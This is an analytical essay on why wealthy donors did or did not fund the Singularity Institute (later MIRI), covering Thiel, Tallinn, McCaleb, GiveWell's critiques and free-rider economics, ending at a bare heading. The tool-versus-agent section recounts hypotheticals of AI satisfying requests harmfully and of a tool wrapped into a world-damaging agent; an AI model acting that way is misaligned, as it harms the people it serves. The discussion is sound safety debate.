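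The dates also make it unlikely that the change of mission alone drove Thiel away. The Institute moved from building AGI to studying its theory in 2010, and he kept giving. In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would concentrate on mathematical research, and he made one of his largest offers that winter. He may never have read the mission statements, which appeared in tax filings that few donors study. In the talk he complained mostly about a change of mood among people he knew, which he placed in 2015, the year his support ended, according to Timelines. Yudkowsky's post appeared seven years later, so it could not have influenced his decision to stop.

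Thiel was also looking back after eight years, and he might have come to see his motives differently in that time. He may also have stopped because Musk and others had begun to give to AI safety by 2015, so MIRI needed him less, or because he had a stake in DeepMind, an AI company. But his answer after the *Zero to One* lecture fits what he said at Oxford, and he gave that answer at about the time his donations were ending. That makes it more believable that fear was never his main reason for giving.

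In August 2024, he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that a company could plausibly promise to build AI safely, cut corners and cause a disaster. But he thought worldwide regulation of AI sounded even worse. He disliked effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time and many of whom worry about AI, but he admitted they were winning the argument. Someone with these views can accept that the risk is real and still refuse to fund a charity that wants to slow AI down.

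The change of purpose therefore changed which donors the charity could attract. In 2002, its aim of building a superintelligence might have put off a millionaire who was afraid of one. By 2015, it no longer seemed in a hurry to build one, which was putting off a donor who was enthusiastic about the technology. If Thiel gave mainly to fund progress, his gifts don't belong in the total donated out of concern.

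### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype. In 2009 he read Yudkowsky's posts on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion convinced him. Tallinn has said he checks an argument for bugs, as he would a program. If he finds none, he assigns the conclusion some probability. He also looked for people who could refute Good's argument, and in 2011 he debated the Institute's work with Karnofsky.

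Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reports instead that Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind first set off his concern. Tallinn's own version fits the dates better, because DeepMind did not exist until 2010. Investing in the company may well have deepened his existing worry, but reading made him a donor, and he was already offering to match gifts to the Singularity Institute in December 2010.

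Around that time, he told an audience at a Singularity Summit event that he had just finished what would probably be the most successful project of his life and was trying to work out what to do next. Unlike many people who worry about superintelligence, he had money, free time and no other cause to which he had already committed both.

Tallinn also funded groups other than the Singularity Institute. He gave small sums at first to capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, and gave more to those who kept going and produced something. By 2018 he had supported between ten and twenty organisations and projects. Nearly all were non-profits, because he thought an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world would have to sacrifice some of one for the other. He also wanted variety because he had become less certain which of several disasters was most likely and which group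 had the best answer.

Tallinn also lent his reputation to the arguments about AI risk. Huw Price, a philosopher who founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, had already heard them many times. According to Tallinn, Price wrote that he began to take them seriously because someone with a record of practical work in software did. Tallinn thought many people needed a respectable name attached to an argument before they would consider it. Price is only one case, but his example suggests that some wealthy listeners may have dismissed the risk because of who was describing it.

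Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in donations to the Institute between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011. Tallinn gave MIRI much more in later years. Kahn cites an estimate that Tallinn was worth $900 million in 2019, and his lifetime donations to MIRI are less than 0.2 per cent of that.

That is a small share for the donor who seems to have been the most thoroughly persuaded. He also gave to several other groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, but the share might still look small if all his gifts were counted. His method kept early grants small, and he did not like to supply too much of any one group's money. In 2018 he said he could not easily give more to a grantmaker he worked with because his share of its funding would become too large, and that it would help if other donors joined him. He had decided only in 2017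 to increase his giving substantially, partly because he thought money might become meaningless if human-level AI arrived, so there was no point in being richest at that moment.

A donor can therefore meet all five conditions and still give only a little of what he could afford. Tallinn gave less because there were too few large recipients and fellow donors, and he would not have given more if he had been more worried.

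Tallinn also gave money to Faculty, a London AI firm in which his investment company held just under 9 per cent. He transferred 350 units of the cryptocurrency ether in January 2018, worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $316,000. Kahn nonetheless describes the transfers as gifts. They paid for research on making AI fair, private, robust and explainable, and their total of $750,000 was nearly half as much as MIRI credits to him over his lifetime. He told Kahn that work on understanding present-day systems might also make it safer to deploy a system smarter than people.

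### Jed McCaleb

McCaleb founded Mt. Gox, which became a large bitcoin exchange, and created Ripple, a payment network with its own currency, XRP. Around January 2014 he gave MIRI $500,000 worth of XRP. Timelines records the gift but not how he came across the charity or why he gave. By then MIRI was offering donors mathematical research on Friendly AI, and it already had enough money for two and a half years of spending, so his gift paid for it to grow rather than to survive.

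McCaleb may have found it easier to give XRP than cash. Tallinn gave Faculty cryptocurrency because he kept most of his wealth in it, and selling it would have brought a tax bill that left less to give. McCaleb may have had the same reason. As the creator of a new currency, he may also have owned more XRP than he could sell without pushing down the price. If so, giving away $500,000 of it would have cost him less than giving $500,000 in cash. MIRI would have faced the same difficulty in selling it.

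He kept giving, though in smaller amounts. In 2020 he funded a $40,000 grant to MIRI that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. The January 2014 gift makes up nearly two-thirds of his lifetime total of $773,137, and he has given at most $273,000 since.

### What the donors had in common

All five donors worked in or around technology, but Thiel was an investor and Martin an author, so the ability to check a technical argument can't explain every gift. Recent wealth is a better explanation. Tallinn had just left Skype, Thiel had sold PayPal in 2002, and XRP was about a year old when McCaleb donated it. A person with a new fortune may have no foundation, no long-standing charities and no staff to advise against a strange cause. Recent wealth explains Martin's gift less well, since he had been writing about technology for decades.

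Several of the first large donors liked unusual projects. Thiel funded settlements at sea, and Tallinn has invested in a company that preserves brains after death. A person willing to pay for these things would not reject the Singularity Institute merely because it was odd. Martin again differs, because he funded a school at Oxford, which is a conventional gift even if some of the school's research is unconventional.

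The role of personal contact is harder to judge. Atkins was a founder of the Institute, Thiel was an adviser to it, and Tallinn spoke at one of its events. Contact may have led them to give, but charities also seek out large donors and invite them to get involved. Thiel became an adviser while his first matching offer was running, and the party came later still. Timelines notes that several of MIRI's larger donors instead discovered it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky began to publish online in 2010.

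Five cases without a comparison group cannot show what causes a person to give, because the same five donors could have come from very different audiences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four rich technologists and one other rich person gave. If 8,000 rich technologists and 2,000 other rich people had heard the arguments, one person in 2,000 would have given in each group, so a technical background would have made no difference. If 2,000 technologists and 8,000 others had heard them, the technologists would have been 16 times as likely to give.

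These five are also the donors people have written about. Robert Zahra gave nearly as much as Thiel in 2007, but hardly anything is known about his reasons, and he may have had none of these traits. A better test would start with people who had the same opportunity to give. The guests at Thiel's party in 2007 would make a good group, because many worked in technology and all had come to the launch of the Institute's conference. Comparing those who later gave with those who never did would show more about why people give than further donor biographies would.

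## Why GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell believed that AI carried enormous risks and thought it a shame that so many people laughed the subject off. He still declined three times between 2010 and 2012 to recommend the Singularity Institute. He doubted that anyone could yet do useful work on the risks, and that the Institute was the right charity to do it. He published his reasons each time, and the Institute's staff and supporters replied publicly, so this is the best-documented case of someone who accepted much of the concern but advised against giving.

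### The first answer, in 2010

In a short post on GiveWell's blog in June 2010, Karnofsky wrote that he did not think a gift to the Institute was a strong opportunity to do good. He knew the Institute only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to its president, Michael Vassar. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit and said he could change his mind in either direction.

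In August a reader named Paul Crowley asked Karnofsky in the comments how the best charity for people alive today could compete with one that reduced existential risk even slightly, if you care about the total amount of good you do. Karnofsky agreed with the point as literally stated, and said that a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 per cent would be worth a lot of money. But he had discussed many proposals for reducing existential risk, and none had convinced him that it would improve humanity's chances more than ordinary good works, which he thought also help by leaving people richer and better educated when trouble comes.

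He also disliked how little the arguments for donating depended on facts about the institute. He thought they would have sounded just as good if it had a different plan and different staff. The size of the future is a reason to care about extinction, but it is as good a reason to give to a useless charity that mentions extinction as to an effective one.

### Pascal's mugging

Some of the Institute's supporters told Karnofsky that, with so much at stake, even a tiny chance that it would succeed justified a donation. He called this Pascal's mugging, an argument that a tiny chance of a vast benefit should outweigh every ordinary use of money.

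An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that $5,000 given to a malaria charity saves one life. A stranger tells you that he could save 10 billion lives with the same money, and you put the chance that he is right at one in a billion. His offer would then save 10 lives on average, ten times as many as the malaria charity. If you lower the chance to one in a trillion, his offer is worth only a hundredth of a life, and the malaria charity is the better choice. But the stranger can then raise his promise to 10 million billion lives, which brings the average to 10,000. He can keep raising the promise, and you have no evidence that would let you lower the probability at the same rate. If you always give wherever the expected number of lives saved is highest, your money will go to whoever makes the biggest claim.

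*Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser 2012) did quote a number of that size. It cited Bostrom's conservative estimate that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10 million billion lives, nearly all of which had not yet begun. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the reply, joined the Institute's staff in September 2011 and later became its executive director.

Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths, provided he trusted the figures. But he would not invest when he had only a feeling that the probability was very low, and he put the Institute in this category. He thought any probability he guessed in such a case would be too large to multiply safely by the potential benefit. He added that anyone confident that the Institute's chance of success exceeded 0.01 per cent should reach a different conclusion.

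Nick Beckstead, who would later comment on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique, answered with the example of voting. In some American states, the chance that one vote decides a presidential election is about one in 10 million, yet nobody calls it a mugging when a friend asks you to vote. An effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lower that risk by one in a billion on average, which comes to about seven lives if you count only the 7 billion people then alive. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could do that much. He admitted a weakness in the comparison, since millions of other people vote whatever you do, while very few were working on existential risk.

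He also argued that you can be unsure of a probability and still be sure that it is above some minimum. He did not know how the copper market would do over thirty years, but he would put the odds of it doing really well at at least one in a thousand.

The copper example is weaker than it looks, because its floor comes from a long history of copper prices, and there was no comparable history of charities making superintelligence safe. Another reader, Ian Turner, had already asked what would happen if a charity that set out to reduce existential risk brought about the end of life instead. If that is possible, a floor under the chance of having *some* effect doesn't help, because the effect might be bad.

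The Institute's staff agreed with Karnofsky about Pascal's mugging. When he told them in February 2011 that he would not endorse their project on an infinitesimal chance of success, they said that other people might make that argument on their behalf, but they did not. Muehlhauser repeated the point in 2012 and said the Institute thought the probability of a large impact was not tiny. So on this point Karnofsky disagreed with the charity's admirers rather than with the charity. The bad argument may still have cost the Institute money, if wealthy people heard it from an admirer before they heard a better one from the staff.

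### Few impressive achievements

In the February 2011 interview, the Singularity Institute's staff were not asking GiveWell to send them new donors, so Karnofsky considered what to tell existing donors. He borrowed two terms from stockbrokers. A "hold" would mean that existing donors should continue and others should not start, and a "sell" would mean that nobody should give.

His main difficulty was that he could not judge the research. He knew little about AI, and the people he thought best placed to assess the Institute's arguments either ignored them or disagreed with them for the same reasons he did. He therefore looked for evidence that a non-specialist could check, and found little. The Institute had no patents or commercially viable inventions, and its publications were in philosophy, which he thought might not be relevant. He thought people with rare insight ought to be able to do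 *something* that many others had tried and failed to do, though he did not claim that building a Friendly AI required a patent.

The staff accepted most of this. They were trying to publish in academic journals and gain more prestigious affiliations, and they saw Vassar's proposed panel of experts as another way to prove themselves. They blamed their thin record partly on changes of direction. Flare, the cancelled programming language, might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided it solved the wrong problem.

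The Singularity Institute's staff would not commit to making commercial products. Their mission was to see a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one, and knowledge that helped people build any kind of AGI could lead to an unfriendly one sooner. Karnofsky suggested harmless fields such as speech recognition and translation, where success would bring in money and prestige and force the staff to test themselves. They disagreed but said they were still discussing it.

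Later events supported the staff's caution more than Karnofsky's examples. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and tested it mainly on translation. A better translation program was closer to AGI than Karnofsky supposed. But a donor in 2011 could not tell from outside whether a group was keeping its best ideas secret because they were dangerous or had no good ideas.

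Tallinn, already a donor, thought the demand for products was misplaced. That May, he told Karnofsky it was like insisting that a cure for a fatal disease also have some other use. He said he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch that the staff were very intelligent and deeply involved in the right problems. His testimony was useful, but the staff had named him as one of their two biggest endorsers, and it concerned their ability rather than anything they had produced.

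### Too early to be useful

The fullest discussion of timing took place in a phone call on 10 May 2011 and in emails that continued until late June. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the whole exchange.

Karnofsky began by asking which of the Institute's papers or tools were likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said that he did not know its research well and that its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem. He would have liked to see tools too, such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut a machine down if it starts to behave abnormally. But he conceded that nobody knew when anyone would need them.

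Karnofsky objected that the work was premature, like trying to design Facebook before anyone was using the Internet, or even before the computer existed. Tallinn replied that he did not see it as an ordinary engineering project. He put the probability that an AGI disaster would kill us at 10% or more, and he compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where you try to save yourself even if it is a bad time for research because the alternative is to do nothing.

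Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei said that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what people imagined that their attempts to defuse it would be the actions most likely to set it off. Karnofsky was willing to suppose that there was a bomb, but said that nobody present knew anything about bombs and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. He argued that people who understood so little were unlikely to have ideas the squad could use, and that they had other important things to do.

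Tallinn's analogy is a good reason to look for a treatment, but not to pay for any particular one. Patients with fatal illnesses often turn down treatments when nobody can explain why they should work. But Karnofsky's advice to wait is also risky, because the bomb squad might never come, or might have come sooner if somebody had called. Tallinn thought the Institute was making that call. AI developers he had spoken to were often unaware of the safety problem, and those who knew about it had often heard of it through the Institute.

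Tallinn and Karnofsky did not disagree much about when AGI might arrive. Tallinn gave at least a 10 per cent chance that someone would create it within twenty years, and Karnofsky said this did not sound unreasonable. He called the Institute's work early because he expected people to build many powerful specialised programs before anyone built an AGI, and any of these might make the work obsolete. For example, a program that was superhuman only at philosophy could quickly redo everything the Institute had done and go much further.

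Some small donors reasoned similarly. In *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden’s advice*, a LessWrong reader said his last donation had gone to a malaria organisation that GiveWell recommended. The benefit of giving to the Institute seemed highly uncertain to him, and he suspected that its work at the time would matter little compared with later work.

### Tools and agents

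Most of the emails concern a type of AI that Karnofsky thought might avoid the danger altogether. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the best plan itself. He thought that almost all existing software was a tool or could easily run as one, and he expected the same of AGI. If he was right, AGI would not need to be given good goals, which was the problem the Institute was working on.

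Tallinn answered that a tool this powerful would be unstable. Someone could turn it into an agent by adding a very simple program that repeatedly queried it for the best next step and then took that step. He imagined a program that would repeatedly query the tool about which data to send over the Internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. But he thought a greedy owner would use it to seize power and ignore research on friendliness, while a well-meaning owner would not connect it to anything until that was safe.

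On 24 June Tallinn wrote that, as he understood it, Karnofsky gave a probability above 99 per cent that the first AGI would be a tool, would have no harmful side effects and would not help anyone to create a more dangerous kind of AGI. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his view but might be close enough for their purposes. Tallinn gave the same scenario less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent, and neither of them had a way to settle the disagreement.

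In May 2012 Karnofsky went further in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long critique posted on LessWrong. He asked readers to imagine that the Institute had designed a Friendly AI and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof of its safety. He thought that switching it on would still carry a more than 90 per cent chance of disaster. The proof might contain a mistake or rely on the wrong definition of safety, and complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. A tool AI would at least allow tests. He concluded that by encouraging people to think about agents, the Institute was more likely to increase the danger than to reduce it, though most likely it would have no effect.

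Yudkowsky responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky 2012). He argued that building a safe tool would take almost the same experts as building a safe agent, because the difficult parts inside the machine are much alike. He also thought that "just report the best plan" is harder to do safely than it sounds. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the machine predicts that he will soon die of it. The patient despairs and kills himself. The prediction was accurate, and it met the request by ending the disease at no cost. In other cases people could not check the advice, such as a DNA sequence recommended as a cure for cancer. Some software also acts without waiting for permission. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the orders.

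Muehlhauser added an argument about competition. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

Yudkowsky made a good case that tools are not automatically safe and that the world could use specialists who understand why. He did not show that the Institute employed enough of these specialists or that they were making progress, which a donor needed to know. Muehlhauser's seventh team is a problem for anyone who relies on tools, but also for the Institute, since Karnofsky had pointed out that a team reckless enough to race ahead would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of friendliness.

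A donor could be 99 per cent sure that Karnofsky was right about relevance and still think the Institute a bargain, because the number of lives at stake also matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AGI disaster, the Institute's work has a 1 per cent chance of being relevant, and relevant work would remove a hundredth of the danger. The work would then reduce the risk by one in 100,000, which in a world of 7 billion people would save 70,000 lives on average. If it cost $10 million in total, that would be about $140 a life, far less than for the malaria charity in the earlier example.

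Karnofsky could resist this conclusion only by relying on one of his other beliefs. He could say that figures like these are guesses and that multiplying them produces another Pascal's mugging. Or he could argue that the work might do harm. If it was as likely to increase the danger by a hundredth as to reduce it by the same amount, its average benefit would be zero, however many lives were at stake. The argument about tools therefore mattered more to his refusal than it might seem, because it was why he thought the Institute could make things worse.

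### Management and the theft

The rest of Karnofsky's critique was about the Institute as an organisation. Muehlhauser saw a draft before publication and commented that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but had not been clearly answered anywhere in writing. Karnofsky printed the comment at the top of the critique and counted it in the Institute's favour. Muehlhauser replied in full in July.

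| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| The Institute had published a huge amount without clearly answering his objections | Partly true. Clear writing takes money, and able people who will accept charity pay and slower careers |
| It had few impressive endorsements | Generally true. As far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get them |
| It avoided tests of its own ability | Tests were a good idea where feasible, but commercial products would be a large distraction |
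| Its staff and supporters believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational | He thought they were more rational than most people, but they had often overestimated it, and the leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation |
| Most of its time went on things other than AI or the theory of friendliness | It had to build an audience first, because until very recently it had too little money and interest to form a research team |

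Karnofsky considered the Institute's endorsements. He had watched Thiel and Ray Kurzweil speak at Singularity Summits and suspected that neither agreed with the Institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Thiel's account at the Oxford Union years later suggests that Karnofsky was right about his views.

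The most damaging item was the theft of $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, equal to 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget for that year. Karnofsky thought a loss of this size at such a small organisation meant a major failure in hiring, financial controls or both. He had also seen no satisfactory public explanation from the Institute.

Muehlhauser wrote in his reply that two former employees had stolen the money from the Institute. Earlier in 2012 the Institute had won court judgments requiring them to repay all of it, and it had recovered several thousand dollars so far. It had also merged its bank accounts so that there were fewer to watch. At least three staff members and a treasurer who was neither an employee nor a board member now checked the accounts regularly.

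The Institute could survive the theft financially. Even if thieves took 22 per cent every year, $780 of a $1,000 gift would still fund its work, and doubts about whether the research was useful could easily reduce the gift's value by more than the theft did. The theft matters more as evidence of how carefully the Institute worked. Its staff proposed to design a machine that would have to be right the first time, yet for a while they had not watched their own bank accounts closely enough. Donors who could not follow the mathematics had to judge the Institute by what they could see, including its bookkeeping, even though mathematicians need not be good at bookkeeping.

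By late 2013 Yudkowsky's work had also moved closer to the Institute's stated purpose. In February 2011 he was writing books on rationality. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), his next task was to write up open problems in Friendly AI, while Muehlhauser, Louie Helm and a colleague ran the administration and the workshops. Karnofsky took part in the conversation and again asked how the staff divided the work.

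### The advice to withhold money

In 2012 Karnofsky also suggested that donors who cared only about existential risk could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account held by a charity that makes grants later at the donor's suggestion. He thought that withholding money would probably serve the Institute's mission better than giving it to the Institute, because the Institute would have a reason to improve and a better group might come along. He rejected the argument that donors should support an organisation merely because it was the only one working on their cause. But he did not want the Institute to lose all its funding, and he thought the case for giving it some money was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it already had.

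Muehlhauser objected that the charity holding such a fund does not have to follow the donor's wishes, though it usually does. More importantly, he thought it would be easier to reform the Institute than to start again, since it already had donors, attention and experience in an unusually difficult field, though he accepted that it had also gained some bad reputation. He wrote that if someone founded a better and equally flexible organisation, the Institute should probably close and try to send its donors there.

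Karnofsky's advice to save the money made sense only if a better recipient was likely to appear. One reader asked him how likely that was within five or ten years if many of the Institute's donors followed the advice. This was a good question, because people rarely start charities in a field whose donors have said they are waiting. The advice was probably right for donors who expected the field to grow anyway, but risky for those who thought its growth depended on the Institute's survival.

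The readers most likely to follow the advice not to donate disagreed about whether it was new. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong discussion of the organisational complaints, one person thought everyone should already have known that giving to the Institute was a bad idea. Another had often heard the opposite on the site and was "rather greatly persuaded" by the critique. There is no sign in the Institute's accounts that the critique deterred many donors, since contributions rose in both 2012 and 2013. However, they might have risen faster without it, and the new management was also raising money more energetically.

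The critique could have had a greater effect on people who had not yet given anything. Karnofsky thanked Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna, among others, for comments on the draft, and noted that they did not necessarily agree with it. Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, later became the main funders of Open Philanthropy. One of the richest potential donors to AI safety had therefore read a detailed case against the field's oldest charity several years before the large grants began. Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of that case, as he explained in 2016. Even in 2012, he told readers that existential risk was a promising area for philanthropy and that GiveWell planned to investigate it, so he was not steering such donors away from the cause.

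### Room for more funding

A lack of room for more funding was a separate reason not to give, and it would have applied even if Karnofsky had admired all of the Institute's work.

The evidence is fairly clear that the Institute had little immediate use for more money in early 2011. In February its staff had no immediate plans for more funding, though they were thinking about better living and working quarters. In May Tallinn said that they seemed to have enough funding for what they were doing, although he wanted them to think about how to expand the search for answers if they had more. A donor who heard this from the charity's own staff and one of its leading supporters had a good reason to give elsewhere that spring.

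By January 2012 the Institute's representatives had told Karnofsky that it did have room for more funding after all, but he complained that they had shown no interest in giving details. The *Strategic Plan* of 2011 had already listed what the Institute would do with another $500,000 a year. This showed that the Institute could spend the money, but Karnofsky probably wanted to know what the spending would achieve. In his critique he welcomed the plan as a step towards openness but found no clear measures by which anyone could judge the results.

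The staff were also thinking of a future Friendly AI project, which might cost several million dollars a year. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that even starting to form a team would take at least a few million a year, along with enough gifted mathematicians who cared about the risk. The Institute could therefore have enough money for its current work but too little for its ambitions. A donor with $3 million in 2011 could not have funded a Friendly AI team, because there was no team to hire. But the donor could have pledged the money for a future team, and the pledge might have made the mathematicians easier to find.

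### Did poverty cause the thin record?

The Institute's defenders could answer many of Karnofsky's complaints by saying that it had published little and managed itself badly because it was poor, and that it was poor because donors wanted to see results first. If that is right, Karnofsky declined to recommend the Institute partly because of problems that earlier refusals to fund it had caused.

Yudkowsky came close to saying this in the comments on Karnofsky's critique. He wrote that the Institute's recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than it had received in previous years. Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, publicly disagreed. He said that many of the changes had cost very little, and that others had cost less than things the Institute had already paid for, such as Ben Goertzel's AGI research and flats in Berkeley for visiting fellows. Much of what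 he had done came straight out of *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. He had no management experience, so he read what experts recommended, asked people who had solved the same problem, and did as they said. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

Yudkowsky then explained that Muehlhauser had misunderstood him, and that he had not meant to blame all the Institute's troubles on a lack of money. He had known that he could not run an organisation himself, and the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. The funding had kept the Institute running until it found someone who could lead it. It had also allowed the Institute to take risks, such as paying Muehlhauser to stay on well before anyone knew he would become executive director.

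On this corrected account, the two men largely agree. Money kept the Institute running until it eventually found a competent manager, but it could have made many of the reforms years earlier for the price of a paperback. The $118,803 stolen from the Institute would have paid the chief operating officer's salary of about $50,000 for more than two years, so poor controls cost far more than hiring somebody to watch the accounts would have. One commenter who had seen several young charities up close thought that most take years to learn these lessons and feel stupid afterwards. That makes the Institute's failures more forgivable, but it doesn't show that a lack of money caused them.

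Poverty is a better explanation for the lack of research, but only a partial one. Muehlhauser mentioned papers that he and his colleagues had outlined and could not afford to write, and a charity that lived on less than $1 million a year could not have hired a team costing several million. But the Future of Humanity Institute may have cost roughly the same to run in its early years, if the guess of $400,000 a year is about right, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that it published far more. It had Oxford's name to attract scholars, and its staff had to publish to win grants. The Singularity Institute had chosen to spend much of its money on conferences, visiting fellows and essays about rationality. Muehlhauser defended that choice as the way to find donors and mathematicians, and the growth in contributions after 2011 gives him some support. Still, a donor who wanted research could reasonably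 hold the choice against the Singularity Institute.

The Institute's record probably kept some money away, since Karnofsky gave it as a reason for his refusal. But a donor could start small, as Tallinn usually did, instead of waiting for the Institute to prove itself or funding a full research team on trust. For about $50,000, someone with Karnofsky's doubts could have paid for one of the unwritten papers and had AI experts review it. The result would have been either the kind of achievement Karnofsky was asking for or a bad paper that saved other donors a great deal of money.

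## Leaving the cost to others, and the biases that advocates blamed

A person could accept everything the Singularity Institute said about superintelligence, admire its staff and still not donate. If other people pay for the work and it succeeds, she survives too. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom used this point to help explain why the world does so little about threats to its survival. He called protection against existential risk a global public good. Nobody can withhold it from people who did not pay, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such a good because whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit.

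### A tenth of a cent

Bostrom made the argument in words, but two conditions capture it. A donor who cares only about herself gives if

own benefit × reduction in risk > cost,

while society gains if

sum of everyone's benefits × reduction in risk > cost.

The benefit is how much money survival is worth to a person. The reduction is how much the gift lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100,000 lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and that each of 7 billion people values survival at $1 million. A donor who pays the $100,000 gains a tenth of a cent, while everyone together gains $7 million, 70 times the cost. But each person has the same reason to leave the cost to someone else, so if everyone is selfish, nobody donates.

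Governments have the same problem, though less severely. In this example, the project costs as much as 100 million people would gain from it. The United States, with about 316 million people in 2013, would gain $316,000 and should pay for the project by itself, while Estonia, with 1.3 million, would gain $1,300 and should not. If the project cost $1 million, the United States would refuse too, although the world would still gain $7 million from it. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) made this argument about nations, and Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, returned to it in a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published.

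Even a world government might spend too little, because most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet. If Bostrom was right that at least 10 million billion lives could lie ahead, lowering the risk by one in a billion would save 10 million of them on average, compared with seven of the people alive today. He noted that future people would pay us vast sums to be a little more careful if they could.

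The free-rider argument is weakest for a rich donor who is very worried. A billionaire might be willing to pay $1 billion to survive, think an AI disaster is 10 per cent likely and believe that $100,000 would remove a thousandth of the danger. The gift would then lower the chance of disaster by one in 10,000, which is worth $100,000 to him, so he would break even without caring about anyone else. Few people can have believed that a gift to the Singularity Institute would reduce the danger that much. Still, free riding should have been less of a deterrent to the richest and most frightened people, whom the Institute most needed, than to anyone else.

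A more serious difficulty is that selfishness would rule out nearly all charity. People in Boston pay for mosquito nets in Malawi even though the nets don't protect them from malaria. In the example, a donor should give to AI safety if she values a dollar's benefit to a stranger at more than about one and a half cents of benefit to herself, and many generous people probably care at least that much. But if she counts only people alive today, she is paying about $14,000 for each life saved, nearly three times as much as at the malaria charity in the earlier example. She may then give to the malaria charity instead, which would not make her a free rider.

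Unselfish people can also leave the cost to others. A donor who wants the research to happen, and does not mind who pays, has little reason to give if she expects Thiel to cover any shortfall, because her $1,000 would mainly save Thiel $1,000. This reasoning would have been sensible in early 2011, when the staff said they had no immediate plans for more money.

### Matching challenges

A matching challenge is a fundraising drive in which a large donor promises to equal other people's gifts up to a limit. It gives people who think Thiel will pay anyway a reason to donate, because he promises to pay only if they do.

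A matching offer does almost nothing for a selfish donor. In the example, it raises her gain from a tenth of a cent to a fifth of a cent, and to break even she would need somebody to add about $100 million for every dollar she gave. Matching does more for people who care moderately about others. If each dollar brings in another, a donor has to value a dollar's benefit to a stranger at only about 0.7 cents, instead of 1.4, for giving to seem worthwhile. A match can therefore persuade people who were already close to giving.

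Thiel's $100,000 offer of 2005–06 and the $125,000 offer that Tallinn and Edwin Evans made five years later both had deadlines. AI safety has no obvious due date, so a person who means to give some day can put it off every year. An offer that ends in January gives that person a financial reason not to wait.

The Institute's 2007 drive for $400,000 cannot have raised that much from small donors and the same again from a large donor matching them. That would have come to $800,000, but the whole year's donations were below $646,000, because Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell gave $323,000, which was most of the total. In 2013 MIRI also described a drive that brought in $400,000 as its largest so far. Either the 2007 target included the matching money, or the drive fell well short.

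Small donors had reason to ask whether the matching money would have come anyway. A small donor's dollar added only one dollar to the Institute's income if Thiel had already decided to give $100,000, but two if his dollar depended on hers. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should have counted her dollar as $1.50. Once other people had given $100,000, another dollar attracted no match, so if the drive was certain to reach that limit, each small donor's gift added less than it seemed to.

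Thiel's large gifts in 2007 and 2010 suggest that much of his money did not depend on a match. In 2005, though, he was new to the Institute, and he would have learned from the response to his offer whether anyone else cared enough to give. Tallinn was probably more serious about his condition, since he disliked supplying too much of any one group's money, and a match limits the large donor to half of what the drive raises. Nobody seems to have asked either man what he would have done if the small gifts had not arrived.

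Experiments with donors to other causes suggest that matching helps a little. In 2007 the economists Dean Karlan and John List reported on letters sent to about 50,000 past supporters of an American political charity. Mentioning a match raised the money received per letter by 19 per cent, but offering two or three dollars for each dollar worked no better than offering one. The three-to-one offer to new donors in MIRI's 2013–14 drive therefore probably did little more than an ordinary match would have. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul found in 2011 that a German opera house raised more by announcing a large gift than by using the gift as a match. Opera-goers and political donors may not behave like readers of LessWrong. But if matching raises donations by something like 19 per cent, it could not have increased a charity's income from $600,000 to $6 million.

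### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

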